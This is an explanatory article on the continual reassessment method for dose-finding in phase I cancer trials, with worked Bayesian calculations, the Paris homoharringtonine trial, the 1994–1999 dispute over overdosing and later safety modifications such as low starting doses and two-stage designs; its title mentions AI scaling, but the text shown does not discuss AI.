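# Safety changes to the continual reassessment method after criticism that it escalated too fast, and what they suggest for AI scaling

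## How the 1990 method chooses a dose

The continual reassessment method (CRM) is a statistical procedure for choosing doses in early trials of cancer drugs. After each patient's result, a statistician refits a model of how risk rises with dose and uses it to choose the next patient's dose. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990), in *Continual reassessment method*, proposed it as a replacement for the counting rules then in use. Cheung (2010), in *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, calls it the first model-based method in the modern dose-finding literature. Critics soon objected that it gave too many patients doses that were too high, and statisticians responded by adding a series of safety rules. Those rules are of some interest to AI developers, who also use fitted curves to decide how large their next step should be.

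### What a phase I trial is for

Doctors run a phase I trial to find a tolerable dose of a new treatment, which later, larger trials test for benefit. For relatively benign drugs, they recruit healthy volunteers and work upward from small doses. *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications to the Design of Phase I Cancer Trials* (Bartroff and Lai, 2010) explains that cancer trials enrol patients instead, because doctors have to accept a real chance of a severe reaction for the drug to have some chance of working. The harm shows quickly but the benefit may take a long time to show, so doctors choose doses based on the harm.

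Before the trial starts, the doctors define a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), a side effect too severe to accept. Each patient either has one or does not. The usual threshold is grade 3 on a standard scale that runs from mild events at grade 1 to deaths at grade 5 (*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*). There are exceptions, such as a grade 3 shortage of white blood cells without fever or infection, which Rubinstein and Simon leave out in *Phase I Clinical Trial Design*.

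The doctors also choose a target toxicity rate, which is how often they will tolerate a DLT. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) puts this rate between 20 and 35 percent in most trials, with a few as high as 40. Finally, the doctors choose a short list of doses, say 100, 200, 330 and 500 milligrams, and number these dose levels from lowest to highest. Wheeler and colleagues cite a review of 197 trials in which the median number of levels was five. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose level whose true chance of a DLT is closest to the target. Because the MTD must be one of the chosen levels, its true rate may miss the target by several percentage points even when the trial picks the right level.

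A target as high as one patient in four or five rests on the assumption that benefit and harm both rise with dose, so a dose with no side effects probably has no effect on the tumour either. *A hybrid design for dose-finding oncology clinical trials* reports that most responses occur at doses between 80 and 120 percent of the MTD. The assumption suits older chemotherapy better than newer targeted drugs. The 1990 method aimed only to find the MTD, but according to *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications*, draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration in 2023 asked developers to look beyond it.

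### The 3+3 design

The traditional way to find the MTD is the 3+3 design. Doctors treat three patients at the lowest dose level. If none has a DLT, the next three patients get the next level up. If exactly one has a DLT, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has one. If two or more patients at a level have a DLT, whether three or six have been treated there, escalation stops. The level below becomes the MTD once six patients have taken it and at most one has had a DLT. The rules need no model or computer, which helps explain why the design remains the most widely used of its kind. The design disadvantages patients who enrol early. If the MTD is level 6, at least fifteen people are treated at levels 1 to 5 before anyone receives it, and those people have cancer and may have few other options. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating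 characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs* cites a review of 41 real 3+3 trials in which about 45 percent of patients received too little of the drug and about 20 percent too much.

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher simulated the existing designs and, in a passage that Bartroff and Lai quote, called their performance "dismal". They blamed this on wasted data, since each decision ignores everything "beyond say the previous three, or sometimes six, responses". A 3+3 trial also has no stated target, so doctors could not set the DLT rate they wanted. The statistician Storer inferred in 1989 that the implied target was 33 percent, but Cheung reports that the true figure is probably lower, between 16 and 25 percent.

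### From a guess to a curve

The CRM starts with the doctors' estimate of the chance of a DLT at each dose level. This list of estimates is called the skeleton. Rubinstein and Simon borrow an example from later work by Goodman and colleagues, in which a trial has six levels, a target of 20 percent and a skeleton of 5, 10, 20, 35, 50 and 70 percent. The prior guess of the MTD is level 3, where the expected chance of a DLT equals the target. After this step, the calculation no longer uses the doses in milligrams, as Brock points out in *Continual Reassessment Method*, a guide to his trial software.

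The next ingredient is a formula that turns the skeleton into a whole family of possible curves. The simplest is the power model:

p = s^a

Here p is the chance of a DLT at a given dose level, s is the skeleton's value for that level, and a is a positive number, the same for every level, estimated from the trial's data. When a equals 1, the curve is the skeleton. Because s lies between 0 and 1, a larger a lowers the risk at every level and a smaller a raises it, without changing the order of the levels. The 1990 paper used a slightly different form of this model, p = ((tanh x + 1)/2)^a, where x is a numerical label for the dose level. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1, so the expression in brackets rises from 0 to 1 and takes the place of s.

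Many later trials use the one-parameter logistic model:

p = exp(3 + bx) / (1 + exp(3 + bx))

Again p is the chance of a DLT and x is the label of the dose level. The function exp(z) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power z. The slope b is positive and is estimated from the data, while the 3 is fixed. To get the labels from the skeleton, the statistician sets b to 1 and solves for x, which gives x = ln(p/(1 − p)) − 3, where ln is the natural logarithm. A skeleton value of 20 percent gives a label of −4.39, and one of 50 percent gives −3. All six labels in the example are negative, so a larger b lowers the risk at every level, just as a larger a does in the power model.

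The constant makes every curve in the family pass through the same point. At x = 0 the slope drops out of the formula, leaving a DLT risk of about 95 percent. Garrett-Mayer (2005), in *Understanding the Continual Reassessment Method for Dose Finding Studies*, explains that designers want this point far above the doses in the trial because the curves can barely differ near it, and they should differ at low risks, where the target is.

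### One patient at a time

Nobody knows the value of a when the trial opens, so the method begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the values a might take. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher used an exponential distribution with mean 1, whose density is e^(−a). According to O'Quigley and Conaway's *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (2010), the three thought this prior satisfactory for simple trials with no more than six doses. The mean of 1 centres the prior loosely on the skeleton. Rubinstein and Simon calculate that, under the same prior in the logistic model, a dose that the doctors guess to have a 20 percent DLT rate has about one chance in three of a true rate above 75 percent.

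Patient 1 now receives level 3. Using Bayes' theorem, the statistician multiplies the prior weight of each possible value of a by the probability of the patient's result under that value. That probability is p if the patient had a DLT and 1 − p if not. The statistician then rescales the new weights to sum to one. This gives the posterior distribution, which becomes the prior for the next patient.

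With the power model, this calculation can nearly be done by hand. If patient 1 has a DLT, the new weights are proportional to e^(−a) × 0.2^a. This is an exponential curve that falls 2.61 times as fast as the prior, so its mean is 1/2.61, or 0.38. If patient 1 has no DLT, the weights are proportional to e^(−a) × (1 − 0.2^a), and the mean rises to 1.38. The 1990 method puts this mean directly into the formula to get a risk for each level. According to O'Quigley and Conaway, its inventors chose this shortcut mainly to save computation. Later versions usually average the risk over the whole posterior instead.

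| Dose level | Skeleton (a = 1) | After no DLT (a = 1.38) | After a DLT (a = 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 32% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% | 41% |
| 3 | 20% | 11% | 54% |
| 4 | 35% | 23% | 67% |
| 5 | 50% | 38% | 77% |
| 6 | 70% | 61% | 87% |

One result at level 3 has changed the estimates at all six levels, including the five that no patient has received. Statisticians call this borrowing information across doses, and it is the main feature of the CRM that the 3+3 design lacks.

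In the last step, the next patient gets the level whose estimated risk is closest to the target, whether above or below it. If patient 1 had no DLT, patient 2 gets level 4, with an estimated risk of 23 percent. If patient 1 had a DLT, patient 2 gets level 1, whose estimated risk of 32 percent is well above the target but is the lowest available. Suppose patient 2 gets level 4. If patient 2 has no DLT, the estimate of a rises to 1.72 and patient 3 also gets level 4. If patient 2 has a DLT, the estimate falls to 0.76 and patient 3 gets level 2. The cycle of treating, updating and choosing repeats until the trial reaches its planned size.

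The size of a dose change depends on the formula as well as on patients' outcomes. With the logistic model, the same skeleton and the same exponential prior on b, the mean of b rises to about 1.56 if the first patient is treated at level 3 and has no DLT. The estimated risks are then 7 percent at level 4 and 16 percent at level 5, so the trial skips level 4 and treats the second patient at level 5.

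### Why the model has only one parameter

The CRM models a drug's toxicity with a curve that has a single adjustable parameter. This is a crude description, and a second parameter would let the curve's height and steepness vary separately. The designers used only one because a CRM trial is supposed to settle on one dose. Once it has, nearly all new data come from that dose and show only the DLT rate there, which is not enough to determine two parameters. O'Quigley and Conaway note that infinitely many pairs of values in a two-parameter logistic curve give the same risk at a single dose. A prior can hide the problem for a while, but they warn that the estimates may behave erratically as data accumulate and the prior's influence fades.

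The drawback is that the fitted curve can't be trusted far from the MTD. The 1990 paper's abstract states that the shape of the whole curve "is of little interest" and that the model need only be roughly right around the target. In a 16-patient example that O'Quigley and Conaway retell, the trial chose level 2, the correct dose for a target of 20 percent. The true DLT risk there was 22 percent, and the fitted model gave 21 percent. At level 1, though, the same curve implies a risk of about 15 percent, five times the true figure of 3 percent. Even at level 2, the 90 percent confidence interval ran from 7 to 39 percent because there were so few patients.

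Mathematical results partly support the local approach. Under certain conditions on the model, a long enough CRM trial settles on the MTD even if the curve is wrong at other doses. Under looser conditions, it settles on a dose with a similar risk. Cheung adds that no guarantee covers every kind of wrong model. These results also concern long trials, and phase I trials are short.

In a short trial, the number of parameters in the model can change the dose it selects. *A200 CRM*, part of the documentation for the software package trialr, works through an example with a target DLT risk of 25 percent. Two patients at level 2 and two at level 3 had no DLT, and then both patients at level 4 had one. Three one-parameter models selected level 2 for the next patient because they estimated the risk at level 3 to be 31 to 33 percent. A two-parameter model estimated it to be 23 percent and selected level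 3. A second parameter can therefore sometimes lead to a higher dose, but Wheeler and colleagues write that one-parameter models are generally more likely to escalate quickly, which makes the trial efficient but puts its patients at higher risk of a DLT.

### Four choices and the reason for them

The formula leaves open where to start, how many patients to treat between updates, how far the dose may move at once and when to stop. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher made a definite choice on each point:

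- The first patient receives the prior guess of the MTD, which in the example is level 3 and not level 1.
- Patients enter singly, and the statistician updates the model after every one.
- The dose may move by any number of levels, up or down.
- The trial ends after a preset number of patients, 20 to 25 by Rubinstein and Simon's account, and the MTD is the dose that the next patient would have received.

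They had an ethical reason for working this way. According to the abstract, they wanted to experiment with doses while still respecting "the ethical demands of established medical practice". A doctor is supposed to give each patient what the evidence suggests is best for that patient. On this view, a patient in a phase I trial has the same claim to the best available treatment as any other patient, and that treatment is the dose that current evidence puts closest to the target. O'Quigley and Conaway state this as a rule that the goal of the study is also the goal for each patient in it.

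Most of the design follows from this principle. Before any data exist, the best estimate of the right dose is the prior guess, so the first patient should get that dose. Starting at the lowest dose would mean giving someone a dose that the doctors expect to be useless. Each result changes the best estimate, so treating three patients before checking the results would leave two of them on a dose chosen with less information than the doctors could have had. Limiting how far the dose can change between patients would sometimes mean giving a patient a dose that is already wrong by the current estimate. Practical considerations determine only the total number of patients.

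The argument depends on the "best estimate", which is the single most suitable dose. It doesn't account for uncertainty in that estimate, and at the start of a trial nobody is very sure of it. It also treats a dose above the target as no worse than one equally far below it. Bartroff and Lai report that Babb and colleagues challenged this symmetry in 1998, since an overdose of a cancer drug can do more damage than an underdose. Bartroff and Lai themselves call the rule "myopic" because it picks the best dose for the next patient without accounting for what that patient's result will teach the doctors about the right dose for everyone after.

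## Why the original method could overshoot, and the dispute about it

A CRM trial overshoots when it treats patients above the MTD because the model has underestimated the risk there. The estimates improve once patients start having DLTs, but until then the model can be badly wrong about doses that nobody has taken. A leukaemia trial in Paris shows how large these errors can be, because its doctors refused to follow the model and published the model's estimates at every step.

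### The homoharringtonine trial

The drug was a semi-synthetic form of homoharringtonine, an evergreen tree compound that doctors in China use against leukaemia. Lévy, Zohar and colleagues gave it to patients with advanced leukaemia between 2001 and 2003, injecting it under the skin twice a day for nine days (*A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)*, 2006). The five dose levels were 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 mg a day per square metre of body surface. The target was 33 percent and the skeleton was 5, 10, 15, 33 and 50 percent, so the prior guess of the MTD was 5 mg.

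According to Wheeler and colleagues, the skeleton came from Chinese data on the natural compound, and the statisticians chose their model and prior only after extensive simulations. The design was more cautious than the 1990 version because it started at the lowest dose and treated three patients before each update. But it did not limit how far the dose could rise in one step.

None of the first three patients had a DLT at 0.5 mg. The model now estimated an 11 percent risk at 6 mg. That was still the closest of the five estimates to the target, so the model recommended 6 mg for the next three patients, twelve times the first dose. The investigators refused "for ethical reasons" and gave 3 mg.

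*Phase I clinical investigation of homoharringtonine* (1984), a report on an American trial of the natural compound, gave another reason for caution. It advised doctors never to exceed 4 mg a day because of the risk of a serious fall in blood pressure. That trial used a different, five-day schedule, so its limit does not carry over directly, but a doctor may know of such evidence, which a model fitted to three patients does not include.

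One of the three patients at 3 mg had a DLT, a rise in blood sugar so severe that it led to a coma. The estimates changed sharply:

| Cohort | Dose given | Patients with a DLT | Estimated risk at 5 mg | Estimated risk at 6 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 mg | 0 of 3 | 3.5% | 11% |
| 2 | 3 mg | 1 of 3 | 39% | 55% |
| 3 | 5 mg | 1 of 3 | 38% | 54% |
| 4 | 5 mg | 0 of 3 | 27% | 45% |
| 5 | 5 mg | 1 of 3 | 29% | 46% |
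| 6 | 5 mg | 2 of 3 | 36% | 53% |

From the third cohort on, every patient received 5 mg. The four DLTs at that dose were widespread swelling with vomiting of blood, a life-threatening fungal infection of the lungs, a rash, and scalp pain. The trial stopped after 18 patients because, by three of its four stopping criteria, more patients were expected to add little information. Lévy and colleagues chose 5 mg as the MTD, with an estimated DLT risk of 36 percent and a 95 percent credible interval (the range that holds 95 percent of the posterior probability) from 16 to 59 percent.

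The final estimate for 6 mg, 53 percent, is close to the doctors' original guess of 50, but nobody took that dose, so its true risk is unknown. If the estimate is about right, three patients at 6 mg would have had one or two DLTs between them. If two of them had DLTs, rerunning the calculation gives 5 mg for the third cohort, the dose it actually received. So the trial would probably still have reached a sound answer by following the model, but the harm would have fallen on the three patients in the second cohort.

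Going slowly would also have had a drawback, because more patients would have been treated below 5 mg, the dose at which two patients went into complete remission and a third returned to an earlier, chronic phase of the disease. Wheeler and colleagues calculate that a 3+3 trial would have treated nine patients below that dose, compared with six in this trial. The DLT at 3 mg would have added another three. The investigators themselves did not follow a strict step-by-step rule, since they chose to skip the 1 mg level and multiplied the dose by six.

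### How three patients at the bottom changed the estimate at the top

The trial used the one-parameter logistic model, with the constant fixed at 3 and an exponential prior with mean 1 on the slope b. The skeleton gives the five doses the labels −5.94, −5.20, −4.73, −3.71 and −3. Under a given slope, the chance that a patient at the lowest dose has no DLT is 1/(1 + exp(3 − 5.94b)). For three patients this is cubed, and multiplying by the prior gives the new weight of each slope:

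weight(b) = e^(−b) / (1 + exp(3 − 5.94b))³

A computer has to find the mean of this distribution numerically. It is 1.70, up from 1 before the trial.

Comparing a few slopes shows why it rises so much. If b were 0.3, the lowest dose would have a 77 percent risk of a DLT, and the probability of three patients in a row without one would be about 1 percent. That probability is 12 percent at b = 0.5, 86 percent at b = 1, and nearly 100 percent at b = 2. The result rules out most of the small slopes but barely distinguishes between the larger ones. The exponential prior has a long tail of large slopes, which gains weight as the small slopes lose it. Slopes above 2 had 14 percent of the weight before the trial and have 28 percent after this result. Under any of them, the risk at 6 mg is below 5 percent.

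Putting the mean into the formula for 6 mg gives 3 − 3 × 1.70, or about −2.1, and a risk of 11 percent. The same step reproduces the estimates that Lévy and colleagues published for the other four doses, so they evidently used the 1990 shortcut. Averaging the risk over the whole posterior gives very different numbers:

| Dose | Skeleton | Mean slope put into the formula | Risk averaged over the posterior |
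|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mg | 5% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 1 mg | 10% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 3 mg | 15% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 5 mg | 33% | 3.5% | 19% |
| 6 mg | 50% | 11% | 28% |

The averages are higher because they include a few small slopes that are still possible and would make the risk very high at every dose, while the shortcut leaves those slopes out. But averaging would not have prevented the jump in this case, because 28 percent is still the estimate closest to 33.

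Neither column shows how uncertain the estimate for 6 mg was. The posterior gives a 40 percent chance that the dose's risk exceeds the target and a one in four chance that it exceeds 50 percent. The CRM's rule for choosing a dose uses neither figure. Rubinstein and Simon describe a different rule, proposed by Babb and colleagues in 1998, under which patients get a dose with only a 25 percent chance of exceeding the MTD. Here 6 mg would have failed that test by a wide margin and 5 mg narrowly, at 25.3 percent. The next dose down, 3 mg, would have passed at 12 percent, and the investigators chose it.

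The model could estimate the risk at 6 mg from patients treated at 0.5 mg because it has only one parameter, so the risk at any one dose determines the risk at all the others. In this model, a 5 percent risk at 0.5 mg implies a 50 percent risk at 6 mg, a 1 percent risk implies 30 percent, and a 0.1 percent risk implies 12 percent. Telling a risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent would take hundreds of patients, yet the estimate at the top of the dose range depends on the difference.

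Rubinstein and Simon calculate that if none of three patients has a DLT, doctors without a model can conclude with 90 percent confidence only that the risk at that dose is below 55 percent. They can't conclude anything about higher doses without making an assumption. The CRM assumes a shape for the dose-toxicity curve, and its estimates depend more on that shape as it extrapolates further from the doses already tried.

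The logistic model gives these distant results a surprising amount of influence. Three patients at 0.5 mg raised the mean slope to 1.70. If the trial had followed the 1990 design and given its first patient 5 mg, one patient without a DLT would have raised it to only 1.63. Even a single patient at 0.5 mg would have been enough for the jump, because the mean slope would have been 1.44 and the estimated risk at 6 mg would have been 21 percent, again the closest to the target.

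### How vague the prior is

Designers often choose the exponential prior because it is vague. This sounds cautious, since the doctors' guesses should then carry little weight against real data. By Rubinstein and Simon's figures, a dose with an expected risk of 20 percent under this prior has a one-in-three chance of a true risk above 75 percent and a 20 percent chance of one below 5 percent.

Direct calculation shows that the prior is even vaguer. That dose has the label −4.39, so its risk exceeds 75 percent when 3 − 4.39b is greater than ln 3, or when b is below 0.43. The exponential prior gives this a probability of 1 − e^(−0.43), or 35 percent. The risk is below 5 percent when b is above 1.36, which has a probability of e^(−1.36), or 26 percent. That leaves a 39 percent probability for risks between 5 and 75 percent.

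The same calculation can show which dose the prior favours as the MTD. In the homoharringtonine trial, the probabilities before any patient enrolled were:

- 49 percent for 0.5 mg
- 10 percent for 1 mg and 3 mg together
- 8 percent for 5 mg, the doctors' own guess
- 33 percent for 6 mg

It is very unlikely that any doctor held these views. Someone who guesses that the lowest dose has a 5 percent risk would not also give it about a 50 percent chance of being the MTD. The prior is spread widely over the slope, but most slopes make every dose too toxic or every dose fairly safe, so the probability concentrates on the lowest and highest doses. After the first three patients had no DLT, the probability that 0.5 mg was the MTD dropped to 6 percent, and the probability for 6 mg doubled to 67 percent. The middle doses gained much less.

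The statistician Møller reported trouble with the exponential prior in 1995. O'Quigley and Conaway cite that work when they say that the method's behaviour under this prior "can be alarming". They attribute this to people using the prior outside the setting for which the 1990 paper recommended it, which was simple trials with no more than six doses and with numerical labels in place of the doses themselves.

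The Paris trial met both conditions and still jumped from the lowest dose to the highest. Unlike the 1990 design, it started at the lowest dose. If it had started at 5 mg, a first patient without a DLT would have moved it up one level, to 6 mg. Starting low protects the first patients, but it also makes larger jumps possible. Møller proposed escalating by a simple rule before using the model to choose doses.

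Another remedy is to change the prior. O'Quigley and Conaway explain that the statistician can divide the parameter's possible values into intervals, one for each dose level, so that a value in the third interval means level 3 is the MTD. The statistician can then give each interval whatever probability the doctors find reasonable. In their example with six levels, level 1 gets 5 percent and each of the others gets 19 percent. A prior built this way can still be vague, but it directly expresses uncertainty about which level is the MTD, which is what the trial is meant to find.

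### The 1994 simulations

The best-known criticism of the CRM predates Møller's. Korn, Midthune and colleagues (1994) tested the method against the standard 3+3 design in *A comparison of two phase I trial designs*, using simulated trials with three different dose-toxicity curves. In such a simulation, the statistician sets the true risk at each dose, has a computer draw each patient's outcome at random from those risks, and runs both designs many times. Because the true risks are known, the statistician can count how many patients each design treats above the MTD, which is impossible in a real trial.

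They objected that earlier comparisons, including those in favour of the CRM, had not fully addressed how the designs would perform as doctors would use them in practice. They reported that more patients received very high doses under the CRM and that its trials took longer.

Rubinstein and Simon, who were both on the team, later described the first finding in more detail. The CRM was substantially more likely than the standard design to treat patients above the MTD, some of them at two or more levels above it. They pointed out that DLTs at such doses may be more serious as well as more frequent. A model that records only whether a patient had a DLT counts a bad rash and a fatal infection the same, so it misses part of the harm.

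Korn's team traced the problem to the rule that every patient gets the dose currently estimated to be the maximum tolerated dose. For the first few patients, that estimate is little more than the doctors' guess about a drug that may never have been given to people. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher had argued that their method did not significantly raise the risk of a dose-limiting toxicity, but Korn's team concluded that it did.

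A trial takes longer when each patient must wait for the previous patient's result. Suppose doctors need a month to see whether a patient has a DLT. Treating 24 patients one at a time then takes two years, while treating them in threes takes eight months. A design can therefore need few patients and still be slow, so whether a CRM trial is longer depends partly on whether length is measured in patients or months.

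### O'Quigley's reply

In *Another look at two phase I clinical trial designs* (1999), O'Quigley rejected the criticism. He wrote that Korn and colleagues had simulated a modified CRM, rather than the one defined in the 1990 paper, and then attributed the results to the original. He ran what he called a correctly defined CRM on the same three dose-toxicity curves, with the same measures of performance. This reversed both conclusions, making the CRM the safer and quicker design. O'Quigley wrote that this was also true in "a very wide class of other situations" that he did not present.

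This objection is serious because, if the results flip when the design is specified correctly, the 1994 simulations are not evidence against the 1990 method. There is also good reason to think the original CRM could do well in such a comparison, because it updates the dose after every result. A DLT can lower the dose for the next patient, so an overshoot may affect only one person. A 3+3 trial treats three patients at a new dose before anyone reviews it.

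The 3+3 design also overshoots more than its reputation suggests. In Goodman's six-level example, which has a target of 20 percent, level 3 is the MTD if the skeleton is exactly right. Under the 3+3 rules, 63 percent of trials would then go on to level 4, where the risk is 35 percent, and 25 percent would go on to level 5, where it is 50 percent. The average trial would treat about 17 patients, just over four of them above the MTD. To make a strong criticism of the CRM, Korn's team therefore had to show that it treats more patients above the MTD than the 3+3 design does, or treats them at more toxic doses.

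The two designs differ in when they overshoot. A 3+3 trial cannot reach level 4 until at least nine patients have tried the lower levels. The original CRM starts at level 3, and the first patient has an 80 percent chance of no DLT, in which case the second patient goes to level 4 under the power model. The third patient has a 52 percent chance of getting level 4 too. This happens even though the doctors' guess was perfect.

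How far the second patient overshoots depends on details that look minor. The table keeps the same skeleton, target and exponential prior, and assumes that the first patient had no DLT at level 3:

| Model and estimate | Second patient's dose level | Estimated risk there | True risk if the skeleton is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power model, mean put into the formula | 4 | 23% | 35% |
| Power model, risk averaged | 3 | 24% | 20% |
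| Logistic model, mean put into the formula | 5 | 16% | 50% |
| Logistic model, risk averaged | 3 | 21% | 20% |

The first row is closest to the 1990 method. Changing the formula for the curve puts the second patient two levels above the MTD, while changing how the risk is estimated keeps that patient at the MTD. All four versions could loosely be called the CRM. The rows show only the first steps in one invented trial and do not reconstruct either side's simulations, but they make it plausible that two competent teams could simulate "the CRM" on the same three curves and get opposite answers.

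### What the exchange left open

The two sides were partly answering different questions. O'Quigley defended the design as its inventors had defined it, while Korn and colleagues wanted to know what would happen when hospitals used it, and hospitals change designs. A few years later the Paris team did so, combining a low starting dose and cohorts of three with the original freedom to jump. If the method is safe only in its exact original form, that supports the critics' concern even if their simulations tested the wrong version. On the narrower question of whether the 1990 design is more dangerous than the 3+3 design, O'Quigley's objection stands unless someone shows that the version he simulated also departed from the 1990 design or that his results depend on favourable cases.

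The choice of curves matters because there are only three. A simulated CRM trial starts at the doctors' guess, so it will look good if the guess is at or below the true MTD and bad if the guess is well above it. In the six-level example, if the true risks were 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 and 90 percent, the MTD would be level 1, but the first patient would get a dose with a 50 percent risk before any data existed. A 3+3 trial would start at the right dose. No simulation can show how often doctors' guesses are wrong by that much, because that depends on the doctors and the drugs.

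The two sides also did not settle how to weigh the harm. Counting patients dosed above the MTD gives the same weight to a dose one level too high and a dose three levels too high. Counting DLTs reflects the greater risk of the higher dose but still gives a rash and a coma the same weight. Anyone who thinks, as O'Quigley and his colleagues did, that a uselessly low dose also wrongs a dying patient will want to count underdosed patients too. Which of two designs ranks higher can depend on which of these counts is used.

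Averages over thousands of simulated trials also hide what happens in any single one. Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, studied the CRM and related methods in trials of realistic size and found that results varied a great deal from one trial to the next, depending heavily on the order in which patients with and without DLTs happened to enrol. A trial may also settle early on a dose that is not the MTD and stay there, which looks like success.

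Goodman and colleagues answered Korn's team in 1995 by changing the method, and most later trials followed them in adding some kind of limit. Practice thus moved towards the critics, though both sides kept their positions. In 2010, O'Quigley and Conaway still judged the method's behaviour in simulations mostly satisfactory.

Wheeler and colleagues recommend that, before a trial opens, the team list the dose the model would choose after every possible result in the first few cohorts. This is a more direct check than either side's averages. In the Paris trial, the first cohort could have only zero, one, two or three DLTs. A computer can work out the four recommendations in a moment, and the dose recommended after zero DLTs would have been 6 mg.

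## Starting at a low dose

In their 1995 revision of the CRM, Goodman and colleagues gave the first patient the low dose that a conventional trial of the same drug would start with, instead of the prior guess of the MTD, as in the original method. Jia (2014), in *Two-stage Continual Reassessment Method and Patient Heterogeneity for Dose-finding Studies*, explains that investigators often prefer this because a trial that starts at the prior guess may skip lower, untested doses. Wheeler and colleagues recommend starting no higher than the prior guess, and possibly at the lowest dose level.

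### Where the first dose comes from

If nobody has taken the drug before, the first dose comes from animal tests. Toxicologists find the dose that kills 10 percent of mice, measured in milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²). Rubinstein and Simon explain that this dose roughly predicts the human MTD. The trial starts at one tenth of it, or at one third of the dose that kills 10 percent of beagles if that is smaller. Suppose these doses are 100 mg/m² for mice and 24 mg/m² for beagles. The mouse tests give a starting dose of 10 mg/m² and the beagle tests give 8 mg/m², so the first patient gets 8 mg/m².

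Testing a second species is a safeguard, because in a review of about 90 drugs, mouse data alone failed to safely predict the human MTD for about one drug in five. European investigators generally test rats instead of dogs, and Rubinstein and Simon report that this is equally safe.

This calculation doesn't use the skeleton, the prior or the dose-toxicity curve, so doctors who have badly misjudged the MTD will still give the first patient the same dose. They do have to assume that people react somewhat like mice and dogs, but dividing by ten leaves a wide margin for error, which the 1990 starting dose lacks.

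Doctors who have evidence from people can start closer to the MTD. Trials in children, for example, usually follow adult trials and begin at 80 percent of the adult dose. In the Viola trial, Craddock, Slade and colleagues (2019, *Combination Lenalidomide and Azacitidine*) gave lenalidomide with a second drug to patients whose leukaemia or a related marrow disease had returned after a transplant of donor stem cells. The trial had seven dose levels and a target of 20 percent. The prior guess was the fourth level, but the doctors started one level lower. In earlier studies, even low doses of lenalidomide after a transplant had led to severe graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. Starting at the third level also left two lower levels to fall back on, while a trial that starts at its lowest level has none.

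Patients tolerated the drug better than the doctors had feared. The trial settled on 25 mg a day, with an estimated DLT risk of 15 percent, although earlier studies had reported trouble at 5 to 10 mg. Of the 21 patients whose results counted towards the MTD, 13 received that dose, and two of them had a DLT. The response rate did not correlate with dose, so the lower doses may not have deprived anyone of a remission, but only 15 patients had enough treatment to be included in that comparison.

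### What a low start leaves unchanged

As the Paris trial showed, a low start protects only the first patient or cohort, because the dose can still jump afterwards. The dose also jumps in the six-level example, even if the skeleton is exactly right and level 3 is the MTD.

Suppose the trial starts at level 1, with the power model and the 1990 prior, and the first patient has no DLT. The estimate of a rises to 1.25, and the second patient goes straight to level 3. If the trial instead treats three patients at level 1 before updating, and none has a DLT, the estimate rises to 1.49. The next cohort then goes to level 4, where the true risk is 35 percent.

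The dose jumps further under the logistic model. If the first patient has no dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), the second gets level 5 whether the first dose was level 1 or level 3, so starting low protects only the first patient.

These jumps happen because a result without a DLT can only lower the estimated risks. The estimates keep falling at every dose level until a patient has a DLT, with no data to show where they should stop. Goodman and colleagues therefore combined their low starting dose with a limit on the size of each dose increase. Other statisticians didn't use the model to choose doses until the first DLT.

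### A simple rule first, then the model

A two-stage design escalates by a simple rule until the first DLT and then uses the model to choose doses. In 1989, Storer suggested a similar design for trials without a model, with one patient per dose level until the first DLT and the conventional rules after that. O'Quigley and Conaway credit Møller with bringing the idea to the CRM in 1995. Her first stage was a variant of the up-and-down procedures, which raise or lower the dose based only on the latest results.

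A year later, O'Quigley and Shen showed that one version of the CRM cannot do without such a stage. Their version has no prior. It uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value of a that makes the trial's results most probable. If three patients at level 1 of the six-level example have had no DLT, the probability of that result is:

(1 − 0.05^a)³

This is 86 percent at a = 1 and 99 percent at a = 2, and keeps rising towards 100 percent as a grows, so no value of a is best. In the limit, the curve puts the risk at zero for every dose, so the highest dose always looks best. If every patient has had a DLT, the best value is a = 0, which puts the risk at 100 percent for every dose. A usable estimate is possible only after at least one patient has had a DLT and at least one has not.

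That first estimate may still be poor. For example, if the only results were one patient with a DLT and one without, both at level 3, the estimated risk there would be 50 percent. But the statistician no longer has to invent a prior, because the first-stage results replace it. O'Quigley and Conaway describe them as a prior made from data.

Potter postponed the modelling further, out of concern about specifying a curve for a drug that nobody had taken. Rubinstein and Simon describe a version in which the dose rises by 50 percent at each step until the first DLT. The statistician builds a model only after that, using the trial's own data. The trial continues until it has treated 18 patients, at least four of them have had a DLT, and at least nine have enrolled since the first DLT.

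### A 16-patient example

To illustrate their two-stage design, O'Quigley and Shen simulated the 16-patient trial that chose the right dose despite a poor estimate of the risk at level 1. The trial had six dose levels and a target risk of 20 percent. Wages, Liu and colleagues (2012) describe it step by step in *Obtaining the Optimal Dose in Alcohol Dependence Studies*. The doctors guessed that the risk at level 3 was 20 percent, but it was actually 45 percent, and the MTD was level 2.

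The first stage treated patients in threes and moved up one level whenever none of the three had a DLT. Nobody had one at level 1 or level 2, but two of the three patients at level 3 did. The probability of all nine results is:

(1 − 0.04^a)³ × (1 − 0.07^a)³ × (1 − 0.20^a) × (0.20^a)²

The first three factors cover the seven patients without a DLT and grow with a. The last covers the two patients with a DLT and shrinks as a grows. The product is highest at a = 0.715, and raising each skeleton value to that power gives the estimated risks:

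| Dose level | Skeleton | Estimate after nine patients | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10.1% | 3% |
| 2 | 7% | 14.9% | 22% |
| 3 | 20% | 31.6% | 45% |
| 4 | 35% | 47.2% | 60% |
| 5 | 55% | 65.2% | 80% |
| 6 | 70% | 77.5% | 95% |

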